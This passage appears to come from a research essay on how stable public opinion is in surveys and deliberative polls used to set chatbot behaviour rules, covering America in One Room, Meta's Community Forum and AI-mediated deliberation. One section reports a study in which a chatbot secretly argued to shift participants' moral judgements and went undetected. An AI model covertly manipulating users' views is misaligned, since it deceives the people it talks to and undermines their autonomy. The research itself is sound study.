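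*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

which moves the result toward 50% by a fraction 2*f* of its distance from there. Here that fraction is 0.3, so a lead of 10 points over an even split shrinks to 7.

This calculation assumes that supporters and opponents are equally likely to change their answers. If that continued, the third survey would show about 55% approval and the fourth about 53%, and eventually the public would split evenly on everything. Page and Shapiro's steady polls show that this doesn't happen. A more realistic assumption is that each person leans one way and sometimes answers against that lean. If 60% lean toward approval and everyone answers against their lean 15% of the time, every survey will show 57% approval, but about a quarter of people will give different answers in any two surveys.

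A result like this is steady enough to support a single default. The table uses the first, harsher assumption, with a 0.15 probability of change throughout, to show where problems arise.

| People surveyed | Approve at first | Expected second time | Chance that the majority has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 57% | practically none |
| 1,000 | 52% | 51.4% | about 12% |
| 100 | 55% | 53.5% | about 20% |
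| 20 | 60% | 57% | about 28% |

Near-even splits are common on questions worth asking. For one pair of patients in the study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants chose the first patient 52.9% of the time but departed from their own usual choice in about 14% of cases. The researchers doubt that anyone could call that patient the public's choice. In the survey by Mitic and colleagues, the majority was below 58% on six of the ten scenarios, even after the researchers excluded from each scenario everyone who had changed their answer to it.

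The last row of the table represents a subgroup. A survey of 1,000 people may include only 20 who are 16 years old and have had an eating disorder, and a developer may want to see their scores most. If 12 of them approve of secrecy, a repeat of the survey has a more than one in four chance of finding no majority in favor among them. These figures cover only the same people changing their answers. Drawing a new sample each time would add uncertainty.

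Inconsistent answers affect a model of one individual most, because there are no other people's errors to offset that person's own. If each answer has a 0.15 probability of changing, the chance that someone repeats all their answers to ten scenarios is about 20%. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's choices between patients and tested it on choices it had not seen. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable, and it tended to rise with the time since the training session. A chatbot that adjusted itself to a user's survey answers would have the same problem, and the user could not tell which answers they would have given differently on another day.

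Boerstler and colleagues conclude that a single survey is adequate where 80% to 90% stability is enough or where people clearly prefer one option. For grave matters, such as who gets a kidney, they say nobody should base a policy on a study that didn't check whether answers change. A rule about when to break a teenager's confidence is serious enough for the same standard to apply.

### Wording, order and the scale itself

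Wording can push everyone the same way, so its effects need not cancel in the total.

Most studies of wording show each version to a different group, so they cannot show how many people would change their answer. Suppose 50% approve of secrecy under "respect her privacy" and 40% under "keep this from her parents". These totals could arise if the wording sways one person in ten, or if it moves 25% of people one way and 15% the other, so that four in ten have no firm answer. To tell such cases apart, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, put both versions to the same people for four kinds of framing effect. They concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgements.

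Order effects are easier to deal with. If a developer shuffles the items and swaps the options at random, a preference for whatever comes first will largely cancel out in the total, though it will still distort individual answers.

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which survey researchers call acquiescence. In the invented survey about the girl who fainted, 44% agreed that the chatbot should keep the matter from her parents, 42% disagreed and 14% chose the midpoint. Suppose that 10 of those 44 points came from people who would agree with anything. If the item had read "The chatbot should tell her parents", they would have agreed with that too, and the result would have been 52% for telling and 34% for secrecy. The change in wording alone would have turned a 2-point lead for secrecy into an 18-point lead for telling. A developer can correct for this by sending each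 version to a random half of the sample, but has to plan it before the survey goes out.

The midpoint can also hide changes in people's answers. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest, 5% or 6% of answers moved onto "neither" between the first two sessions and about as many moved off it. A chart would have shown a middle group of roughly constant size, even though many of its members were different people. A 4 can also mean that the respondent doesn't care, can't decide, hasn't understood, or thinks both options are wrong, as the invented jury did. Adding "I don't know" and "neither of these" as separate answers would help to distinguish these meanings. Dropping the midpoint, as Mitic and colleagues did, forces undecided people to choose, and some of them will then choose differently each time. A researcher who asks twice can detect that indecision from the changed answers, but a developer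 who asks once would mistake it for an opinion.

### What anonymity adds and removes

The case for anonymous answers is that they allow candour. A girl who has hidden an eating disorder can give secrecy a 7 in an anonymous survey, but might not say so in a room full of other people's parents. In a Hong Kong experiment on chatbots and moral opinions, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tried to encourage this candour by using an experimenter who could not understand Chinese, the language of the conversations, and who told participants so. Deliberative polls also allow some of this candour, because participants fill in their questionnaires privately.

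Anonymous respondents have little reason to read carefully, because nobody will ever question them about their answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong included an attention check, an item that anyone who reads the instructions will pass. In the first session 67 of 461 people failed it, and in the second 68 of the 356 who came back, or 19%. The participants were paid adults selected for their good record in earlier studies. The researchers excluded those who failed, but a developer who circulates an open link without such a check will count inattentive answers along with the rest.

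Some of the participants whom Keswani and colleagues followed came to rely more and more on the one detail that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired and taking a short cut, or they may have worked out what they cared about. A developer should prefer their earlier answers in the first case and their later answers in the second, but the choices look identical in both. The researchers call this a fundamental limit of learning from choices alone, and want future surveys to collect people's reasons as well.

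Complete anonymity also rules out the retest. Every study in this section relied on matching a person's second answer to their first. Without that match, a developer can repeat a survey and compare the totals but cannot tell how many people changed their answers. Code numbers held by a survey company preserve most of the candour and allow both a second round and a follow-up question. Mitic and colleagues had such numbers but collected no written comments, so they could identify which respondents changed an answer but not what they were thinking.

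### Five minutes of argument from a chatbot

Unlike a simple retest, the study by Teng and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot between the two ratings. The 53 participants, with an average age of about 23, read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. They rated each from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to the chatbot for five minutes, and rated it again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot tried to change the rating without saying so. It argued for leniency if the participant had answered above 5 and for strictness if they had answered below 5. In the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether cats or dogs are better.

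Ratings of the scenarios the chatbot argued about moved in the direction it argued. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 when 47 of the participants answered again two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average among the 26 people in that analysis rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7 two weeks later. After neutral chats, the average stayed at about 5.6, and was 5.4 two weeks later. The neutral-chat result is modest evidence, from one small group, that average ratings are stable over time. The control groups in the public forums on AI provide more evidence of this.

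One weakness of the design is that ratings that are partly noise drift toward the middle even without any intervention, because someone who gives an unusually high score one day will tend to give a lower one next time. The chatbot also always pushed toward the middle, and averaging high and low ratings together across the neutral conversations could hide such a drift. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that ruled out drift as the explanation. Their comparison also cannot show that the effect is specific to AI, because the neutral chats contained no moral argument, and a leaflet or a persuasive friend might have been as effective.

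The shifts were also narrow, in that people who had come to see an act as less wrong did not reliably want a lighter punishment for it. This suggests the conversation had changed their rating of the act but not the principles behind it, though Teng and colleagues think people judge punishment by a partly separate process.

Of the five tests, the same people's average ratings passed aggregate stability, holding for two weeks when nobody argued with them, but they shifted under counterargument within five minutes. That counterargument was a one-sided push from a machine with a hidden aim, whereas deliberation uses balanced briefing papers and opposing witnesses, so the result is weak evidence of what deliberation would do.

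Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the one that talked about pets, so asking respondents whether anything has influenced them would probably not reveal a chatbot's influence. A developer that surveys its own users may be surveying people who have already discussed similar scenarios with its product. A retest two weeks later would not expose the influence, because people would give the same shifted answers again.

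## What deliberation changes in people's opinions, and how long the change lasts

The Hong Kong chatbot argued one side of each case and hid its purpose. America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in 2019, provides some of the best evidence of how balanced argument affects opinions, because its organisers also surveyed a control group and surveyed both groups again the following year.

### America in One Room

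NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited a national sample of American registered voters, and 523 of them completed a long weekend of discussion in Dallas. A control group of 844 stayed at home. Both groups rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). In Dallas, participants alternated between discussions in groups of about 13 and question sessions with competing experts, each lasting 90 minutes.

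*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) focuses on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply. On each one, at least 15% of Democrats started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other. Most members of each party who took a side also leaned toward their party's end. By the end of the weekend, the party averages were closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. On 20, the change was significant compared with the control group, whose answers hardly moved. Those 20 include a trade agreement that both parties ended up supporting.

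The table shows the average ratings for five of the proposals.

| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Rejoin a Pacific trade agreement | 7.2 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
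| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The parties sometimes moved closer together even though one of them moved away from the middle. Democrats already opposed admitting fewer refugees and came to oppose it more strongly, but the gap shrank because Republicans shifted even more in the same direction. On the Green New Deal, a programme of spending on infrastructure and renewable energy, the parties moved slightly apart.

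The most important comparison for a developer is between the trade agreement and the bond, because Democrats' initial ratings gave no indication of which proposal would keep their support after deliberation. They rated the two similarly at first, at 7.2 and 6.8, and a survey would have found fairly solid support for both. After the weekend, the trade agreement's rating had risen to 8.6 and the bond's had fallen to 3.5. The share of Democrats in favour of the bond had dropped from 62% to 21%. In the discussions, Democrats worried about what such programmes would add to the national debt.

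Participants who started at the extremes moved closer together on all 26 proposals. Ordinary variation in how people answer the same question twice could explain some of this movement, since a person who starts at 0 or 10 can only move inward, but each change was significant in comparison with the control group.

The weekend also made participants warmer toward the opposing party. On a scale from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest), Democrats' average rating of the Republican Party rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' average rating of the Democratic Party rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings stayed about the same.

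### Ten months later

Fishkin and colleagues surveyed the participants and the control group again in July 2020. They averaged each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a single score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Participants' scores had largely returned to where they started. Some difference from their first answers remained, but it disappeared when the researchers compared participants with the control group over the same period. Changes on a few individual proposals may still have lasted, because the score averages all 26.

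The warmer feelings faded as well. A note in the follow-up reports that the improvement had reversed in much the same way as the opinions, although Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite the follow-up as evidence that deliberation has persistent effects on hostility between parties.

The results for voting were different. In October 2020, more than a year after Dallas, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Participants were also somewhat more likely to say they would vote. Fishkin and colleagues found no sign that different kinds of people had dropped out of the two groups. They suggest that the weekend caused a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely, became more confident that their opinions were worth hearing, and learned more about politics on their own.

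The changes of opinion in Dallas explain only a small part of the voting gap. Biden's lead was 24 points larger among participants, which means his share of the vote was about 12 points higher. The researchers estimate that the shift in policy views over the weekend made participants about 2 points more likely to vote for him, or 6 points among people who had started near the middle. The weekend seems to have had a more lasting effect on how people took part in politics than on what they thought about the proposals. That may be good for democracy, but it doesn't give an AI developer a rule for how a model should behave.

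### What has to last

Fishkin and colleagues expect opinions to revert this way because memories fade, people go back to their usual friends and media, and new events bring new, often one-sided arguments. They don't think this undermines the advice people gave while the issues were fresh.

Whether that holds for a rule that will govern a chatbot for years depends on why people went back. If they forgot the arguments, their opinion at the end of the weekend is still the better informed one, and a developer can reasonably keep relying on it. If new facts changed their minds, that opinion may be out of date. If they had shifted during the weekend because they liked their group and wanted to compromise, and then recovered their own views at home, the developer should trust the recommendation less. The follow-up survey cannot distinguish these explanations. Researchers could do so with an experiment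 that reminds a random half of the participants of the main arguments just before the later survey. People who had merely forgotten the arguments should move back toward their opinion at the end of the weekend.

A developer needs the result of deliberation to be repeatable, but doesn't need the participants' opinions to last. In the invented poll about the girl who fainted, agreement with keeping her secret fell from 43% to 29% over the weekend. Suppose that ten months later the same 400 people are back at 41%, and the developer brings together 400 new people, who start at 42% and finish at 30%. Hardly anyone's change of mind has lasted, but two separate samples have reached the same conclusion after hearing the arguments. This repeated result is a sound basis for a rule presented as following informed advice, though the developer still has to explain the rule to users who never heard those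 arguments.

There is a little evidence that such results repeat. In 2021 a different national sample of Americans deliberated about climate and energy. According to *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), almost all the significant changes were toward doing more about climate change, and the Dallas sample had also moved in that direction on the environment overall. The questions and format differed, so this is far from a proper replication. A developer that wants a rule to last would do better to ask a second sample exactly the same questions a year later, or sooner if the facts change, for example if automatic alerts to parents become much more accurate.

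### Information, reflection and discussion

A deliberative weekend combines several things that might change people's opinions, including the invitation, the briefing papers, time to think, the experts, the organised discussions and the conversations over lunch. If the briefing papers caused most of the change, a developer could attach them to a scenario survey instead of holding the weekend.

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, isolated the effect of the organised discussions in a deliberative poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut. The poll covered a plan to expand the local airport and a proposal for towns to share tax revenue. A random half of the participants discussed revenue sharing first and the airport second, and the other half did the reverse. Everyone had received the same invitation and briefing papers, but halfway through the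 event each half had discussed a different issue, so a difference between the halves at that point reflects the discussion.

J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports in its summary *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* that the discussions produced most of the change in opinion on revenue sharing. Their effect on opinions about the airport was smaller, probably because people had been hearing and arguing about it for years. J-PAL adds that opinions also changed more on less prominent issues in other deliberative polls. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues cite this experiment and a later one by Sandefur and colleagues as evidence that people who receive only information change their opinions little or not at all.

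A 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, a question the country was already debating, fits the point about prominent issues. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among people who took a side, 57.0% initially wanted construction to resume. The share was 59.3% after they had received presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after three days of deliberation. The three days made no visible difference to the balance between the two sides, though these totals omit undecided people and could hide individuals who switched in opposite directions.

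Few people have ever argued about most of the questions in a behaviour specification, such as whether a chatbot should keep a teenager's secret or what an agent may do with a bank account. In this respect, the questions resemble revenue sharing more than the airport or the reactors. If the pattern holds, deliberation would change opinions most on these questions, and a survey score would be the poorest guide to people's considered judgement on them.

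Discussion may supply personal experiences that are hard to put in a briefing paper. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) cites a study of 65 people in eight groups in which sharing personal experiences had a significant effect on opinions, and another in which statements backed by reasons produced more change. In Dallas, many participants had relatives or acquaintances who were in the country illegally, and their stories entered the discussion. Republican opinion also changed most dramatically on immigration. The share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return fell from 79% to 40%. A group discussing the girl who fainted might include someone who had starved herself at 16, or a father who found out too late.

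A third factor is private reflection before a group discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment with three conditions, including one in which an AI system guided people's reflection and one in which they did a static exercise. Opinions moved in the same direction in all three, but after discussion the distance between the two most extreme members of a group shrank by 0.56 points with AI guidance, 0.45 with the static exercise and 0.37 in the remaining condition. Reflection seems to have helped people converge, which is not necessarily an improvement, since a group can also converge on a mistake.

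A survey could cheaply supply information and prompt reflection by showing respondents a page of arguments for and against secrecy, stating that parents cannot read the chats, and asking for a reason on each side before the score. This would be worth doing to correct plain factual mistakes. But Zaller and Feldman found that prompting people to think first did not make their answers more stable, and the New Haven experiment suggests that a briefing paper alone changes little. Discussion with other people changed opinions most in New Haven, and an ordinary questionnaire leaves it out. A developer could measure the effect of that omission by randomly giving a third of respondents only the item, a third the briefing as well, and a third the briefing and an hour of moderated discussion.

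### How discussion can distort opinion

Deliberation can change people's opinions without improving them. In 2005 David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together small groups of residents in two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Disagreement within the groups also shrank, even in the answers people gave privately afterwards. Psychologists call it group polarisation when people who already lean one way talk to each other and end up leaning further.

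Sunstein gives two causes. When most members of a group agree, they hear mostly arguments for their own side, and they also adjust their opinions to fit in with the people around them. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues reply that deliberative polls are designed to counter both. Organisers assign people to groups at random, so Democrats meet Republicans. The briefing papers and the experts present both sides. Moderators bring up arguments nobody has mentioned and keep their own views to themselves. In Dallas, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. Groups don't vote, and people give their final answers confidentially.

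The Dallas results show that this can work, since the parties moved closer together when, on Sunstein's account, they should have moved apart. They don't refute the Colorado result, which came from like-minded groups. Random assignment helps less when most of the public already agrees. If 80% of people favour a rule, more than half of randomly drawn groups of 12 will contain no more than two opponents, and about one in 14 will contain none. In such groups the briefing papers and the moderator have to supply most of the opposing case. Opinion on some questions about AI may be this one-sided. A developer should check whether groups with no dissenters reached a more extreme result than the others.

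*Deliberative Distortions* notes that making a collective decision may change the effects of a discussion. This additional risk matters more for citizens' juries than for deliberative polls.

Some people also talk much more than others. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, cite earlier research showing that speaking time in human groups is often highly unbalanced by status and gender. If the confident members of a group share an opinion, the rest may hear it repeatedly and mistake repetition for support. A moderator can invite quiet people to speak, but has to do it in front of everyone. Stanford researchers have built an online platform that replaces the moderator with software. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes how it privately prompts quiet participants,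 sometimes with an argument the group has neglected. The platform also manages a queue of speakers, and in the 2021 climate poll it limited each turn to 45 seconds. Equal speaking time removes one obvious source of unequal influence, though others can remain.

People choose whether to attend a deliberative poll, and those who give up a weekend to discuss tax revenue may be more curious or more open to persuasion than their neighbours. In New Haven, 133 of the 1,032 people in the interview sample (13%) took part. Because organisers interview people before inviting them, they can compare the initial answers of those who came and those who stayed away. The Dallas participants resembled the control group on five of seven questions about political knowledge, and were no more inclined to think that people who disagreed with them had good reasons. These similarities are reassuring, but they don't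 show that the people who stayed at home would have changed their minds in the same way.

### Cheaper forms of deliberation

Moving a deliberative poll online saves the cost of hotels, travel and moderators. In the 2021 climate poll, 962 people deliberated online in 104 groups on the Stanford platform, while a control group of 661 answered essentially the same questions. Answers to 22 of the 27 most polarised questions changed significantly compared with the control group. On many issues, Republican support for action on climate change rose from around 35% to 55% or more.

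In a more direct test in Finland, described by Gelauff and colleagues, Grönlund and others randomly assigned people to deliberate in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A second trial in Nepal, with audio only and more technical problems, had mostly similar results. Gelauff and colleagues helped build the platform, so they have an interest in its success, but random assignment makes this good evidence that software can replace the moderator. Organisers still have to recruit a sample, write balanced briefing papers and find experts. People are also less likely to turn up online, and those who do miss the meals and coffee breaks where participants get to know each other.

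#### Statements written by AI

The Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, saves more. A team led by Tessler and Bakker at Google DeepMind published the original experiment in 2024, and *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system works. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts several statements that the group might agree on. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings like votes in an election. Members then rank the best drafts themselves and criticise the winner. The system uses their criticisms to write revised statements, and the group chooses again. One question takes about 15 minutes.

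*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI-written statements to those written by human mediators. Tessler and colleagues report that groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority extra weight. They found similar results in a demographically representative British sample, which they called a virtual citizens' assembly. But *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) notes that this assembly lacked the usual fact-finding and expert testimony.

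These results compare an AI mediator with a human one. Because they don't include what group members would have concluded after briefing and several days of discussion, they can't show whether the group's statement reflects considered judgements or just skilfully worded first impressions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also describes Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with the purpose of deliberation.

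Agreement is a particularly poor target for a behaviour specification. In the case of the girl who fainted, everyone might endorse the statement that "the chatbot should respect her privacy while taking her safety seriously", but training a model on that sentence would not settle whether it should tell her parents. Anthis and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked AI agents to discuss rules for large groups of AI systems. The simulated people whom the agents represented accepted general statements so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers switched the task to dividing a fixed budget among four priorities, so that more for one meant less for another. A developer could force similar trade-offs by having groups decide specific cases instead of approving principles.

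#### Agents that speak for people

In the main experiment by Anthis and colleagues, 746 Americans each tried three ways of dividing a budget for AI safety. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then joined the discussion on their behalf. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the policy itself. On a scale from 1 to 10, average satisfaction was 7.6 for joining the discussion, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single system. Participants rated sending an agent about as fair as joining the discussion themselves.

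In the experiment, even participants who spoke for themselves talked only with AI agents, so the study measured whether people liked the process, not whether it led to the opinions they would have formed by deliberating with other people. Participants' own preferred budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion and 13.9 when an agent took part for them. Some of that movement would probably have occurred if they had answered twice even without a discussion.

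The agents' influence also depended on their instructions. In almost 6,000 simulated discussions, agents told to write at greater length or cooperate less pulled the final budget closer to the wishes of the person they represented. Anyone can therefore gain influence by editing their agent's prompt, much as talkative participants can by dominating a discussion. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to extend human participation, not to replace it.

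#### Simulated participants

The cheapest version has no human participants. Jang and colleagues tested it against the result of the Korean poll on the two reactors. For each of six language models, they created 498 agents using the recorded age, sex, province, occupation and party of people who had answered the first survey. The agents answered the question, read summaries of both sides and discussed the issue in groups of six for three rounds.

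They did not match the real panel at any stage. At the start, between 29% and 89% of agents that took a side favored resuming construction, depending on the model, compared with 57% of the real panel. At the end, all six models produced a majority for stopping construction, although 59% of the real panel had voted to resume it. The models correctly named the poll's outcome when the researchers asked them directly, but still did not reproduce it.

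In a related test on other Korean policy questions, the simulated agents' changes of position mostly did not depend on what other agents had said. The agents replied to each other and gave reasons for both sides, and 35% to 50% of them changed position. But when the researchers hid the other agents' contributions, so that each agent saw only its own earlier words, the groups finished in nearly the same place. A convincing discussion in which many agents change position is therefore no evidence that a simulation has predicted what people would decide.

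The simulated discussion was more limited than the real one, which had experts and moderators and lasted three days, so the comparison is imperfect. But the agents were already inaccurate before any discussion began.

Jang and colleagues suggest using such simulations to find arguments rather than to predict opinions. The agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave over the three rounds. A developer writing a briefing paper about teenagers' secrets could search the agents' transcripts for points its staff had missed. The researchers could not check whether real people would raise the same arguments, because their human data recorded opinions but not reasons. The developer could check this by comparing the agents' arguments with recordings of a few human groups before writing the paper.

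## Deliberative polls on AI chatbots and agents

Over the last weekend of October 2023, Meta sponsored online deliberative polls in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States on proposals for how chatbots should treat their users. Across the four countries, 1,545 people deliberated and 1,108 more formed the control groups. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports how participants rated the proposals before and after deliberating, and how the control groups' average ratings changed over the same period. It is the fullest published comparison of people's views on chatbot behaviour before and after they discussed the questions.

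### Recruitment, sponsor and time

The polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 adults from its online panels, which people join by choice. About a third said they were interested in an online discussion. The organisers invited 3,974 of these people to deliberate and assigned the other 1,502 to the control groups. Of those invited, 39% took part and completed the final survey, from 32% in Brazil to 44% in Spain. In the control groups, 74% completed it. The participants were about 9% of the people YouGov first interviewed.

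YouGov then weighted the answers, counting some people's more than others' so that each sample matched its country on age, gender and education, and in the United States also on race. Chang and colleagues conclude that the results hold for each country's general population. That is too strong, because weighting on these traits can't correct for having too many people who like technology. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar less than a year after ChatGPT came out, so the forum probably attracted people who were keener on chatbots than the general population.

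Meta chose the four countries and ran the forum with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the British government. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials and provided many of the experts, and Stanford researchers wrote the report. These are reasonable safeguards against biased briefing materials, but the wording of the proposals still favours Meta, the sponsor, in places. Several describe a chatbot using people's data to offer "the best user experience", or drawing out their feelings to offer "the greatest potential support". None mentions advertising, or keeping people on an app for longer. The briefing materials gave arguments on both sides, but at the first interview people had only the wording of the proposals to judge by.

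The discussions were also short. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes 166 small groups of ten. The platform's records, published by Gelauff and colleagues, show 3.8 scheduled hours of group discussion per person, but an average of only about two hours actually spent in the groups. With 38 proposals on the agenda, that is just over three minutes per proposal, shared among ten people. Even counting the separate sessions with experts, participants had much less discussion than during the long weekend in Dallas. Where opinions hardly changed, more time might have changed them further.

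### Would a developer have written a different rule?

One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to offer the best experience "even if the user is not informed". Participants rated this and most other proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). After deliberation, support among Americans fell from 43.7% to 34.0% and opposition rose from 35.7% to 51.8%. Opinion also reversed in Spain, where support fell from 44.9% to 37.9% and opposition rose from 36.2% to 47.2%. In Brazil and Germany, more people already opposed the proposal than supported it, and opposition grew to 57% and 62% respectively.

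The same questionnaire included a version of this question in which the user is informed about the chatbot's memory, and 67.2% of Americans supported that version before any discussion. A developer who compared the two answers would have concluded that users should be told, and deliberation strengthened the case for this rule. A developer who had asked Americans only the first question, and only once, might have given a chatbot a memory without telling anyone.

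A third version informed users and also let them see and delete their chat history. Participants valued this addition more after deliberation. At the first interview, the third version's average rating was just 0.07 to 0.25 points higher than that of the version that only informed users, depending on the country. After deliberation, the gap was 0.48 to 0.74 points. It grew in all four countries, which deliberated separately, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A developer relying on the first survey could have decided that a delete button was not worth building.

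Something similar happened in Brazil with a question about whose perspectives a chatbot should draw on. Before deliberation, 53.5% of Brazilians approved of using the user's national organisations "regardless of their human rights records", and 53.4% approved of using them unless they conflicted with human rights, so the condition seemed to make no difference. After deliberation, approval fell to 43.7% for the first option and rose to 61.3% for the second. Behaviour specifications consist largely of qualifying clauses like this one, which people answering a long questionnaire alone may skim over. A group that spends even three minutes on such a clause is more likely to notice its effect.

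Opinion barely changed on the proposal that chatbots should use other data, such as a person's online activity, for personalisation if that person allows it. Support went from 83.9% to 83.2% in Brazil, from 58.6% to 58.4% in Germany and from 67.7% to 70.6% in the United States. Support rose by eight points in Spain, but the average rating did not change significantly in any country.

Support for a version of the same proposal that left out permission also hardly changed. After deliberation, 65.0% of Brazilians supported using people's online activity to personalise a chatbot, but only 30.2% supported using their past conversations without telling them. This is odd, because someone's browsing is surely no less private than what they typed to the chatbot itself. The most likely explanation is the wording. Participants read in the second proposal that users wouldn't know, but the first didn't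 mention permission, so they could assume users had given it. If so, rewording a proposal can change people's answers even after they have deliberated.

### How often the leading side changed

For 26 of the proposals, Chang and colleagues give the percentages for and against in each country, which makes 104 results. The leading side changed in seven of them, all shown in the table. The last column gives the difference-in-differences, which is the change in participants' average rating minus the change in the control group's. On past conversations, for example, the average rating fell by 0.97 points among American participants and by 0.37 among American controls, so 0.60 points of the fall can be attributed to deliberation.

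| Proposal | Country | For / against before | For / against after | Change beyond control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | United States | 43.7% / 35.7% | 34.0% / 51.8% | −0.60 (significant) |
| Use past conversations without telling the user | Spain | 44.9% / 36.2% | 37.9% / 47.2% | −0.49 (significant) |
| Let an assistant give answers that some find offensive | Brazil | 45.0% / 32.8% | 37.3% / 38.0% | −0.43 |
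| Let an assistant give answers that some find offensive | Spain | 38.4% / 35.1% | 40.7% / 42.9% | −0.47 |
| Let an assistant give answers that some find offensive | United States | 42.3% / 40.1% | 38.3% / 42.6% | +0.44 |
| Design chatbots to be humanlike | Germany | 41.9% / 37.0% | 39.6% / 45.4% | not reported |
| Design chatbots to be humanlike | Spain | 37.7% / 41.1% | 53.7% / 33.2% | not reported |

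In each of these cases, the leading side started with 45% or less. In 68 of the 104 results, one side had an outright majority before deliberation, and none of those sides lost its lead, though five slipped below half. Among the 36 results without a majority at the start, about one in five reversed. People also changed their answers most often on close calls in the retests. This pattern suggests that a developer could accept survey results where one side has a clear majority and use deliberation for the rest.

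The Dallas weekend is a reason not to rely on that too heavily. Most Democrats there supported the bond for newborns at first, and few did by the end. Democrats were only part of the sample, but a majority can disappear when discussion raises a serious objection, and two hours for 38 proposals leaves little time to find one.

The results for a further ten proposals, on sources and perspectives, give only the percentage in favour. That percentage crossed 50% in six of 40 results. In Germany, for instance, support for relying mainly on sources from the user's national organisations rose from 42% to 51%.

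### How much changed without deliberation

The control groups also provide good evidence that averages are stable from one survey to the next. Across 36 proposals and four countries, their averages moved by 0.17 points on the eleven-point scale, counting rises and falls alike, compared with 0.31 for participants. A developer who repeated such a survey with the same people could therefore expect nearly the same averages. The published tables contain no individual answers, so they can't show whether each person answered the same way both times (test-retest stability).

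Even this small drift matters when the average is close to the midpoint. On using past conversations without telling the user, the American controls' average fell from 5.14, just on the favourable side of the midpoint, to 4.77. The Spanish controls' average fell from 5.07 to 4.85. These were the two countries where participants reversed their view, and the controls crossed the midpoint too, without any discussion. The first questionnaire may have made them warier by prompting them to think about the issue. Participants moved significantly further, so deliberation did have an effect, but a developer who had asked the controls again might also have noticed that the initial support could easily change.

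American opinion on offensive assistants shows why a control group is useful. Support among participants fell from 42.3% to 38.3%, and opponents came to outnumber supporters. However, the control group's average rating fell by 0.58 points, compared with only 0.14 for participants, so there is no sign that deliberation caused the reversal.

Of 144 difference-in-differences results, 30 were significant: eleven in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. If deliberation had no effect, about seven would be significant by chance, so most of the 30 are probably real, though nobody can say which ones. Among the controls, 13 of 144 changes were significant, which is also somewhat more than expected by chance.

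The German results need the most caution, because participants and controls already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before deliberation. The largest German effect, 1.01 points, was on drawing information mainly from the user's national organisations. Participants rose from 5.32 to 5.80 while controls fell from 6.02 to 5.49. Some of this effect may have arisen because groups that start apart partly by chance tend to move closer together at the next survey. People who gave up part of a weekend may also differ from controls who only had to complete a second form.

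### Fewer people without an opinion

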